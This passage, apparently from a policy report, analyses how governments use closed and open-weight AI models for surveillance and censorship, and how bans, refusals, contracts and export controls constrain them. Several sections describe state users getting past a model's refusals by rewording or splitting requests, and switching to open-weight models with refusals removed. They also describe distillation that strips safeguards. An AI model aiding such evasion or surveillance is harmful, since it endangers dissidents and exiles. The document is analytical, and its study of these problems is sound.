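The local model also needs less computing power than the number of SIM cards suggests. Older kinds of software can store call records and match voices. If the language model writes a dossier only when an officer submits a number, it doesn't need to process everyone's messages. A modest server could probably handle that work, though Anthropic does not describe the hardware.

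Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) mentions Mali alongside a broader claim from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement made Claude too troublesome. Mali is weak support for that claim, because Anthropic describes the local models as part of the platform and does not say that the consultant adopted them because of the ban. An intelligence service that records phone calls has good reason to keep the recordings off an American company's servers, even if the company would allow the work.

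Klein's claim is still plausible, and Anthropic can see users run into refusals and leave. But Axios doesn't report how many users did this or give another example, so it is impossible to tell how common the switch is.

Timing mattered more than the choice of model, because software that a closed model has written still works after the provider closes the account. Anthropic caught the commercial vendor while the platform was still a pilot that depended on Claude to sort posts. It acted against the Malian consultant too late to prevent deployment.

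### What the companies could see

Developers of closed services can see operations that governments normally keep secret. OpenAI read internal status reports from people who harass dissidents. Anthropic saw the templates for Chinese dossiers and saw that Mali's software had no warrant check. Journalists and researchers usually have to wait for such material to leak, which may happen years after the events.

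Both companies also found users interested in the same person, Li Ying. The police-linked user in OpenAI's first report described attacks on Li, the social media team in its second report wanted insults aimed at Li, and the Chinese police unit in Anthropic's report monitored Li's account. The developer of a downloadable model could not have recognised any of these connections.

Al-Monitor ran an AFP story, *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), on the day Anthropic published its findings. Traoré (2026) covered the Mali case in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* for PressAfrik, a news site in neighbouring Senegal. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reported that members of a US House committee on China said they were reviewing the findings of OpenAI's first report. NTD has links to Falun Gong, one of the groups that Chinese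 agencies watch.

Malian lawyers and journalists can learn from Anthropic's report what Lakana 360 is called, which agency is behind it and that its warrant check is off by default. Without the report, they might not know there was anything to challenge, though exposing the system cannot switch it off.

The companies can also share information with each other and with social media platforms. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who was mass-producing political tweets. Anthropic found no government involvement, but the case suggests that users who misuse one closed service may move to another, which gives a second company a chance to notice them.

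### What Citizen Lab's researchers want

In October 2026, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, published an analysis of Anthropic's cases, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. They call on AI companies to curb the misuse of American technology by governments that pursue critics across borders. The anoni.net community summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

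The researchers see lower cost as one of the main changes. Watching exiles used to require linguists, trained analysts and programmers, and Claude replaced some of them in the cases Anthropic describes. Exile communities leave a lot of information on social media and organisations' websites, which a model can compile into a report on who knows whom, where people are and what pressure might work on them. A few staff can produce such reports repeatedly once the model is built into a fixed routine.

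The cases do not establish that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. But digital threats can do harm without physical violence. Earlier interviews with affected people by the same researchers found that such threats cause fear and isolation, and lead some people to censor themselves or stop campaigning.

Pundyk and colleagues want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category from domestic surveillance and propaganda. They recommend that detection systems look for suspicious combinations of tasks instead of obvious words. A user who monitors social media, locates people, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses is more worrying than one who only monitors social media. This could help detect users who split a project into harmless-looking tasks, if the company can link those tasks across sessions and accounts.

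It would also flag some innocent people, so a person would have to check before closing accounts. A human rights group that tracks threats against exiles, for example, may monitor accounts, work out where a video was filmed and record which families are at risk.

The researchers also want companies to warn people who have been targeted. Google and Apple already notify their customers of suspected state attacks, but someone whose posts end up in a Chinese dossier may never have used Claude, so Anthropic may not have their contact details. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. They also want companies to preserve evidence in case a victim later goes to court.

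All of these recommendations require the developer to have access to the prompts, so they wouldn't help with models deployed locally. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response to the recommendations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with open-weight models, so their accounts of catching dangerous users on closed services also promote closed services. OpenAI's June report is openly partisan. In it, the company presents its work as "democratic AI" and describes an influence campaign that targeted OpenAI itself. In its September report, Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on Claude's answers, so it has a direct dispute with some of its open-weight rivals.

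The failures these reports describe are easier to believe than the successes, because they make the companies look worse. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent cases in which a police student got a list of ten people by rewording a request, or a state security bureau used Claude for many sessions without interruption.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Each company can report only what it detected, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Neither company publishes how many requests state users made or what share its models refused. The nine-in-ten refusal rate covers only one Iranian user's openly malicious requests, so it doesn't show how often the models refused other requests.

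The reports also can't show whether state users prefer closed models. An agency that used only DeepSeek on its own machines would never appear in them. Careful agencies are the most likely to work that way, so the users OpenAI and Anthropic caught may have been the careless ones.

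## How far do refusals, bans and contract terms hold a government back?

A restriction on a closed model costs a government only what the government can't get elsewhere. An agency that loses Claude will turn to the best substitute, such as an open-weight model, another company's closed model or more analysts. Its loss is

loss = value of the closed model − (value of the best substitute − cost of switching)

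Suppose a police bureau gets work worth 100 from Claude, and could switch to Kimi and get work worth 95 after spending 3 on the change. If it were banned from using Claude, the bureau would be 8 worse off, regardless of how much harm the work did.

A model's value to an agency depends partly on secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic can read what ordinary customers send them and have published some of it, so a careful intelligence service may prefer a weaker open-weight model on its own server. A ban on using the closed models would not hold such a service back, because it would avoid them anyway.

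### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured the gap from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 reached it at the start of September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at these levels earlier.

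The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

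*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. If so, the longer lag is closer to what a user would notice.

A surveillance agency that switches from Claude to Kimi K3.1 Pro in December gets a model with a higher general score than any Claude model used by the operations in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic had disrupted all of those operations by the end of August, and by Raschka's measure no public model reached Kimi's score until September. In 2023, switching from a closed model to an open-weight one would have meant using a much weaker model. In SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

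### What a ban takes away, task by task

The general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a weak guide to how well they sort posts. The indexes that measure it have to use problems hard enough to separate the best models, such as long programming jobs, and recognising a complaint about a mayor is much easier. In the Bluesky moderation test, a censor who lost access to OpenAI's closed model and switched to either open-weight model would have had fewer false alarms, though Google's closed model had the fewest.

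Switching models also takes little work for this task. The censor can give the new model the same written policy and check its answers on a few hundred posts. Running costs may fall, since Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found an open-weight model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Checking posts against a fixed policy is such work, so a ban on using closed models for it barely hinders a state.

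Profiling one person takes more skill, but the volume is small. According to Anthropic, an Iranian security organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, or about 18 a day. One server running an open-weight model could summarise that many people's posts. A closed model is more likely to have an advantage in hard cases, such as reading an unfamiliar dialect or deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues didn't test open-weight models on matching accounts, so it isn't known how much less accurate they would be. An agency's written instructions, such as the Chinese state security bureau's manual for Claude, would mostly work with an open-weight model too.

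Banning an agency from a model it uses to write monitoring software matters mainly if the ban comes before the software works, which did not happen in Mali. Even then, the agency may be able to switch models easily, because programmers often use a separate tool that sends their requests to whichever model they choose. Anthropic found people using DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code, its own programming tool. Mozilla judges that either an open or a closed model will do for jobs under eight hours.

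The loss is probably largest for long investigations, in which an AI agent searches, reads and follows leads for hours with little supervision. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 98 percent per step, the chance is 13 percent.

Using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Mozilla estimated that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and that open models catch up in about 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person around 12 hours. An agency using open models could make up some of the difference by splitting an investigation into shorter jobs and having an officer check each result. There is no documented case of a government running long investigations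 with open-weight agents, so this use is only *possible*.

Hardware adds modestly to the cost of switching. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights alone need at least 14 H100 chips, which would rent for about $390 a day at the price SemiAnalysis used for gpt-oss-120b. Even a poor state can afford that. A service that wants the chips in its own building has to buy them and find people who can run them, which may be harder than finding the money.

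### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation helps open-weight developers keep up with closed models, because they can train their own models on a closed model's answers. If they can also get the closed model's reasoning, their models can learn how to reach those answers too.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese developers reached it through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic counted these exchanges, each consisting of a request and a reply:

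| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

All five publish open-weight models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and its traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the same pattern in an earlier round, which Anthropic disclosed in February. In that round, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and new accounts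 replaced banned ones within hours.

These numbers measure the developers' effort but not how much they gained from it. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily tell how much a campaign improved a model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected, but it competes with them and was the one that attributed the campaigns to them.

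Distillation also can't close the gap entirely, because a developer can't copy a model until it has access to it. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

A model distilled from a closed one doesn't necessarily keep its safeguards. An intelligence service that downloads a model distilled from Claude may therefore get some of Claude's ability without its refusals, and never has to open a fake account itself.

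### Security users who reached Claude without knowing it

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, presenting its answers as their own models' and keeping copies for training. One Moonshot customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This customer, who thought they were using Moonshot's model Kimi, submitted surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city police bureau. The system used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

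Anthropic is the only source for both cases, so they count as *reported*. They show a weakness in bans by country, since a Chinese security user can get help from Claude without trying to evade the ban. Because the requests went to Claude, the cases are not examples of police using open-weight models.

They also show that choosing a Chinese model is not enough to keep an agency's work private. DeepSeek can forward requests sent to its own service, but not those sent to a copy running on a police server. So when an agency announces that it uses DeepSeek, readers can't always tell which model handles its requests unless the agency also says where the model runs.

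### Do open models refuse less?

The nearest public test covers hacking and biology rather than censorship or surveillance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model would therefore probably not refuse to summarise a dissident's posts, but the evidence is weak because developers train refusals separately for different subjects.

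No comparable public test seems to exist for requests to censor posts or watch people. A useful test would give each model the same job twice, once with the purpose stated and once without. Some state users got past Claude's refusals by rewording or splitting up their requests, so a test that used only blunt requests would make closed models look safer than they are. A useful test would also have to include versions of the open models that users have altered to remove refusals.

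### What governments get as paying customers

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy bans users from profiling or scoring activists, journalists and dissidents, or building dossiers on them. Anthropic gave the US Defense Department different terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms, as of January 2026, allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but not of foreigners.

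The department used a special version of the model, Claude Gov, which gives Anthropic much less control than an ordinary account does:

| | Ordinary Claude account | Claude Gov at the Defense Department | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained in | Adapted for national security work | Trained in, but the owner can remove them |
| Automatic checks on use | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see; can't intervene | Only those the owner installs |
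| Rules on surveillance | Ban on profiling dissidents, among others | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Depends on the licence; often none |
| What the developer can see | Requests and replies | No direct view of use | Nothing |

For the department, a closed model is nearly as private as a downloaded one. The court found that the department's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

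A government that is an official, paying customer can also explain its purpose to the developer and negotiate a fix for refusals, which a contractor can't do if it is disguising its purpose behind an ordinary account. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to get the agency the access it needed.

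Other developers' rules also depend on who is buying and how. The Israeli army, for example, got OpenAI's models through Microsoft after OpenAI refused to give the army's Unit 8200 direct access. Microsoft later enforced its own terms against the unit.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum in January 2026 requiring every Defense Department contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". A supplier that signs such a contract gives up any surveillance rule stricter than the law.

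### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The dispute started in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, American officers can read public posts without a warrant, a rule that made more sense when an officer could read only a few hundred a day. A language model could read everyone's posts, and the law might still not require a warrant for any of them.

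Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. Domestic mass surveillance is only a *possible* use, because the dispute is about permission and is not evidence that the Pentagon has used a model this way.

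On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then applied the label, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

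The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief for the other case. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. It also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

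The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) judged on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The case was still open in late November.

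The dispute offers mixed evidence on how easily the department could do without Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so it may have been able to get another closed model without the surveillance ban. But Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and kept pursuing a contract after the designation. Even if a rival accepted its terms, the department would still have to replace software that people already use.

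The dispute also made the terms public. Anthropic had a written ban on mass domestic surveillance to defend, so Americans know that the department rejected it. The department would not have needed to ask anyone if it had downloaded an open-weight model.

### Are refusals worth anything against a state?

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have made it moot to try to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The argument is stronger for censorship, since sorting posts takes less ability than breaking into a network. It is strongest for China, whose agencies have capable domestic models, engineers and companies eager to sell to them. Chinese police had announced uses of DeepSeek long before Anthropic published its cases, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's advice. For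 sorting posts and routine profiling, the evidence supports Uren's view that restricting access achieves little.

The opposing case is that refusals and bans cause delay and expense, especially for states and contractors with few engineers. Mali's intelligence service relied on one consultant and Claude. Two Iranian units that shared no staff or code each used Claude to solve the same problems with a central surveillance database, which suggests that neither had enough technical help. Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phones' identifying signals. Losing a good programming model would hinder users like these more than it would hinder a Chinese ministry.

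Still, none of these cases shows how long a refusal would have delayed the work. The Malian consultant could have tried an open-weight model from the start, and such models have since become better at programming. If open-weight models lag by a few months in ability, the delay may be shorter than that, because a less capable model may be good enough for the job. But a ban can also set a small project back more than the lag suggests if the only person who understands the software has to learn new tools or loses unfinished work.

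In the clearest example of a safeguard making users give up, the user was a developer, Zhipu, rather than a security agency. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. The refusals protected Fable, but Zhipu only had to look for the least protected model that was still good enough.

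Public exposure is harder to escape by switching to a better open model than a refusal or a ban is. Anthropic's report named the commercial surveillance vendor. A contractor that sells to several governments has more reason to fear being named than a ministry does, because customers may not want a supplier that lets an American company read its work. This harm is plausible, but nobody has shown that the vendor lost a sale.

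Companies can see what state users are doing only while those users keep choosing closed services. Strict refusals and quick bans push them towards local models, where nobody outside sees the work. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says this has already happened in some cases. If a company instead watches a suspicious account for another month, it may learn who the targets are, but the account's owner also gets another month of help in finding them.

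## What does the trade in surveillance technology show?

Governments were buying surveillance systems from foreign companies long before language models could process their citizens' posts. Some of those companies later stopped selling, under legal pressure or by choice, and their customers had to find replacements. In 2023, for example, the Canadian company that supplied Pakistan's internet filter withdrew from the country, and a Chinese company supplied a new filter the same year. Such cases are an imperfect guide to what restrictions on AI models might achieve, because a network filter is much harder to copy than a file of weights.

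### Who buys facial recognition, and when

The best statistics on this trade cover facial recognition, which matches faces in camera footage to a database of known people. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers announced sales of surveillance AI between countries from 2008 to 2021. The researchers started with a 1,300-item bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and found that 313 items described real deals. They then used software to search company websites and news reports for more, and had people check the results. In total, they found 1,636 deals, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

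Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. The two groups differed mainly in who bought from them. The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies.

| Buyers | Deals with Chinese companies | Deals with American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Established democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Autocracies are poorer on average and buy less advanced technology of every kind, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other exports such as robots and lasers. On that comparison, Chinese companies were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. For American companies the difference was close to zero.

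American companies' own rules don't seem to explain the pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had banned some sales: IBM to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. But Chinese sales already leaned towards autocracies, though less strongly, before Microsoft adopted the first of these bans in 2018.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal was about 7 percentage points higher. Unrest was not linked to purchases of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese technology, and established democracies didn't buy more when they had unrest. Chinese arms sales, however, followed a similar pattern.

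The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from just below zero to about 15 points. Allowing for each country's long-term trend raises the estimate to nearly 10 points, which only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

The timing also leaves some doubt about whether unrest caused the purchases. Beraja and colleagues infer that it did because purchases were no higher in the years before or after unrest. But the data are annual, so a government that ordered cameras in March and faced protests in October would be counted as buying them in a year of unrest. Their measure of unrest is also broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

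In countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of elections also tended to decline. The researchers suggest that a regime tightening its control may both buy the technology and weaken elections, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain link for American technology. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. If those six transitions were distributed randomly among the 44 countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 11 percent of the time.

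### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Police in China seem to respond to unrest by buying more facial recognition technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats with government contracts for the technology. It found that police in a prefecture, an area that usually covers a city and its surroundings, bought more in the quarter after unrest.

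That makes the effect of the technology hard to measure. Troubled places buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the cameras cause the protests. The researchers got around this with the weather:

1. They took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind, and recorded whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day.
2. A statistical program picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder, for instance, mattered on days when there was unrest elsewhere.
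3. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

A stock of police facial recognition one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of protest-favoring weather by about a quarter. Weather that would normally add eight protests in a prefecture would add about six in one with the larger stock. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

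Police forces choose how much facial recognition to buy, unlike the weather, so the forces that bought the most may have differed in other ways. The researchers tested some alternative explanations, including police hiring and local officials' chances of promotion, and none explained the result. The effect falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in their simplest calculation, but meets it in some of the others. The evidence is reasonably good that facial recognition reduced protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

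A year after buying the technology, police forces were also recruiting fewer people. A larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs, since someone still had to examine the matches.

The contracts helped the sellers as well. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. Companies with such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting. Demand from the Chinese police therefore helps explain why China sells so much of this technology abroad.

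This evidence doesn't measure the effects of language models. The Chinese contracts date from 2013 to 2019 and the export deals end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Police can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest, while a language model might help them find the post that called for it, so language models could have a larger or smaller effect on protest than facial recognition. Counting deals also wouldn't work for open-weight models, because a government can download them for free without making a deal.

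Facial recognition worked best when police also had good camera footage for it to analyse, and this result may be the more useful one. A language model likewise needs posts or messages to process, and some governments have paid foreign companies large sums for the means to intercept them.

### What Geedge's customers had to install

In September 2025, a leak exposed the business of Geedge Networks, the Chinese company whose researchers were exploring the use of language models on intercepted data. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leak contained 572 gibibytes of documents, source code and finished programs from Geedge and a related laboratory. The research group InterSecLab analysed more than 100,000 of the documents and found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country that InterSecLab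 could not identify. Geedge also worked on similar systems in Xinjiang and other parts of China.

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects internet traffic as it passes through a country's networks. It can block websites and VPNs, track mobile subscribers in real time and apply different rules in different regions. The gateway is not a language model. Geedge's work on language models is still in development, and it is not known whether any of those models is open-weight.

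Internet providers have to install such a filter, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), so a government can't just download it and switch it on. In Myanmar, the provider Frontiir put Geedge's hardware in its data centres, though it denies helping with censorship or surveillance.

Intercepting people's traffic can take far more equipment than analysing what they write. ADLINK, a Taiwanese company, shipped 1,708 network appliances to Geedge in 2019 and 2020, and they ended up running the filter in Kazakhstan, according to *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026), which summarises a later InterSecLab report. By comparison, 15 H100 chips running a small language model could, in the best case, process 100 million posts a day.

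Pakistan is the best-documented customer. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) combines the leak with commercial trade records to trace the suppliers of two systems. The Web Monitoring System is the national filter, and the Lawful Intercept Management System gives the armed forces and the intelligence service access to phone calls, text messages and locations. The table adds details from *Shadows of control*, Amnesty's slide presentation on the investigation, and from The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*.

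| What Pakistan needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Filtering technology | Geedge, China |
| Network equipment for the filter | Niagara Networks, United States; early on, also reused Sandvine equipment from Canada |
| Additional software for the filter | Thales, France |
| Servers for the filter | A Chinese state-owned IT company |
| Help with deploying and maintaining the filter | A Hamson, a local company |
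| Places to intercept international traffic | Cable landing stations and exchanges |
| Phone interception system | Utimaco, Germany |
| Monitoring centre for intercepted data | Datafusion, United Arab Emirates |
| Access to phone networks | Phone companies, which the regulator requires to install the system |

The interception system can monitor more than four million people at a time. An officer can enter a person's phone number to get their calls, texts and location. The officer can also see which encrypted websites the person visited, but not what was on the pages.

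A language model could summarise the text messages and call transcripts, but it could not read pages that the system never decrypted. There is no record of Pakistan using one for this, so it is only *possible*.

The leak also released Geedge's source code, which made the filter a little like an open-weight model. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built the gateway from the leaked files and ran it on their own machines. They could study its blocking rules, but their copy censored nobody because no country's traffic passed through it. A government with the same files would still need access to the cables that carry its country's traffic, suitable machines, and staff to keep the rules up to date.

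An agency that wants to use a language model to read private messages must first build or buy an interception system if the country doesn't have one. It doesn't need such a system to use a model on records it already holds. Public posts on X or Facebook still have to be collected, but a contractor can do that without intercepting network traffic, as the makers of Qianyue claimed to do.

Geedge's customers also depend on the company for new versions and repairs, and a vendor can be pressured. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its developer goes out of business.

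### Monitoring systems for the Belt and Road

Geedge sells tools for blocking and intercepting traffic. The closest thing to a Chinese product for reading what foreigners write is the opinion-monitoring platform that Minzu University's minority-language laboratory wants to build. Ryan and colleagues found that the laboratory's website describes opinion monitoring for Belt and Road countries as well as for China's minority regions.

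This is much weaker evidence than the Geedge leak. It includes no foreign customer, contract or installed system, so the Belt and Road work counts as *in development*. It is also unknown whether the laboratory builds on open-weight models. The description would fit either a service for foreign governments or one that tells Beijing what people in those countries are saying. The second would be easier to set up, because the laboratory could work from China and collect public posts without any foreign government's help.

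If the laboratory finds foreign buyers, they might value the language skills more than the software. A Central Asian police force can download a general model for free, but may not find one that reads Uyghur well.

### What American companies sold to China

China itself once bought policing technology from abroad. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation* (2025) concludes that over 25 years American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the country's surveillance state. Kang's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (2025) describes the evidence, which includes more than 20,000 leaked emails from the Chinese surveillance company Landasoft, thousands of pages of classified Chinese government documents, and over 4,000 procurement bids. Three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic.

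In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design a policing system for censoring the internet and pursuing groups such as Falun Gong. IBM now describes any such relationships as "old, stale interactions" and says it has no knowledge of anyone abusing the old systems. Companies also advertised to the police. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese partner promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition", and sales material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and the disk-drive maker Seagate used Communist Party phrases such as "stability maintenance". All four companies say they follow the relevant laws.

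Landasoft is the most useful case for understanding open weights. It resold i2, IBM's software for police analysis. According to its leaked emails, it copied i2, adapted it for the Chinese market and built a platform on the result that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of i2 ever reaching Xinjiang's regional police. Cutting ties could not remove any software Landasoft had already copied. A company in Landasoft's position would not need to copy an open-weight model in secret, because the weights are available to download.

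i2 is not a language model, and much of this history is old. Chinese companies have since built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it. The dependence has not gone entirely, though, because the AP found that contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products are still common, often through third parties.

American law had gaps as well. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the US banned exports of military and policing equipment to China. Sanctions experts told the AP that the ban doesn't account for newer technologies or general-purpose products that police can also use. Databases, for example, are harder to restrict than handcuffs because both hospitals and police use them.

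### What the US listing did to Sandvine

Sandvine, the Canadian company that supplied Pakistan's first filter, is the clearest case of an export control changing a seller's behaviour. It made equipment for managing network traffic that governments could also use to block websites. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, largely because Egypt's government had used its products to censor news and human rights activists, as Law360 explains. Companies on the list need a special licence to receive American goods and technology, and the department would probably have refused Sandvine one, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*.

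Sandvine changed course within eight months. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), it had left 32 non-democratic countries, started to leave 24 more, and added human rights experts to its leadership. Sandvine (2024) said it was moving to sell only in democratic countries. It now operates as AppLogic Networks.

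The bureau treats this as proof that the Entity List works, and the listing does seem to have changed Sandvine's own behaviour. But the bureau was judging its own policy, and it announced how many countries Sandvine had left, not how many filters had stopped working. A customer might have kept using the old equipment, bought another company's, or lost its filter.

Pakistan kept its ability to censor after Sandvine pulled out in 2023. Geedge supplied a replacement that year, and the early version ran partly on Sandvine equipment that was already there. Sandvine left before the listing, so the listing can't have caused the change of supplier.

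Evidence is missing for the other countries. A proper test would involve checking, for each of the 32, whether the government found a new supplier, how long that took, what it cost, and whether people could reach more blocked websites in the meantime. Egypt would be the most informative case, since its censorship was the reason for the listing.

### What the 2019 listings did to Chinese companies

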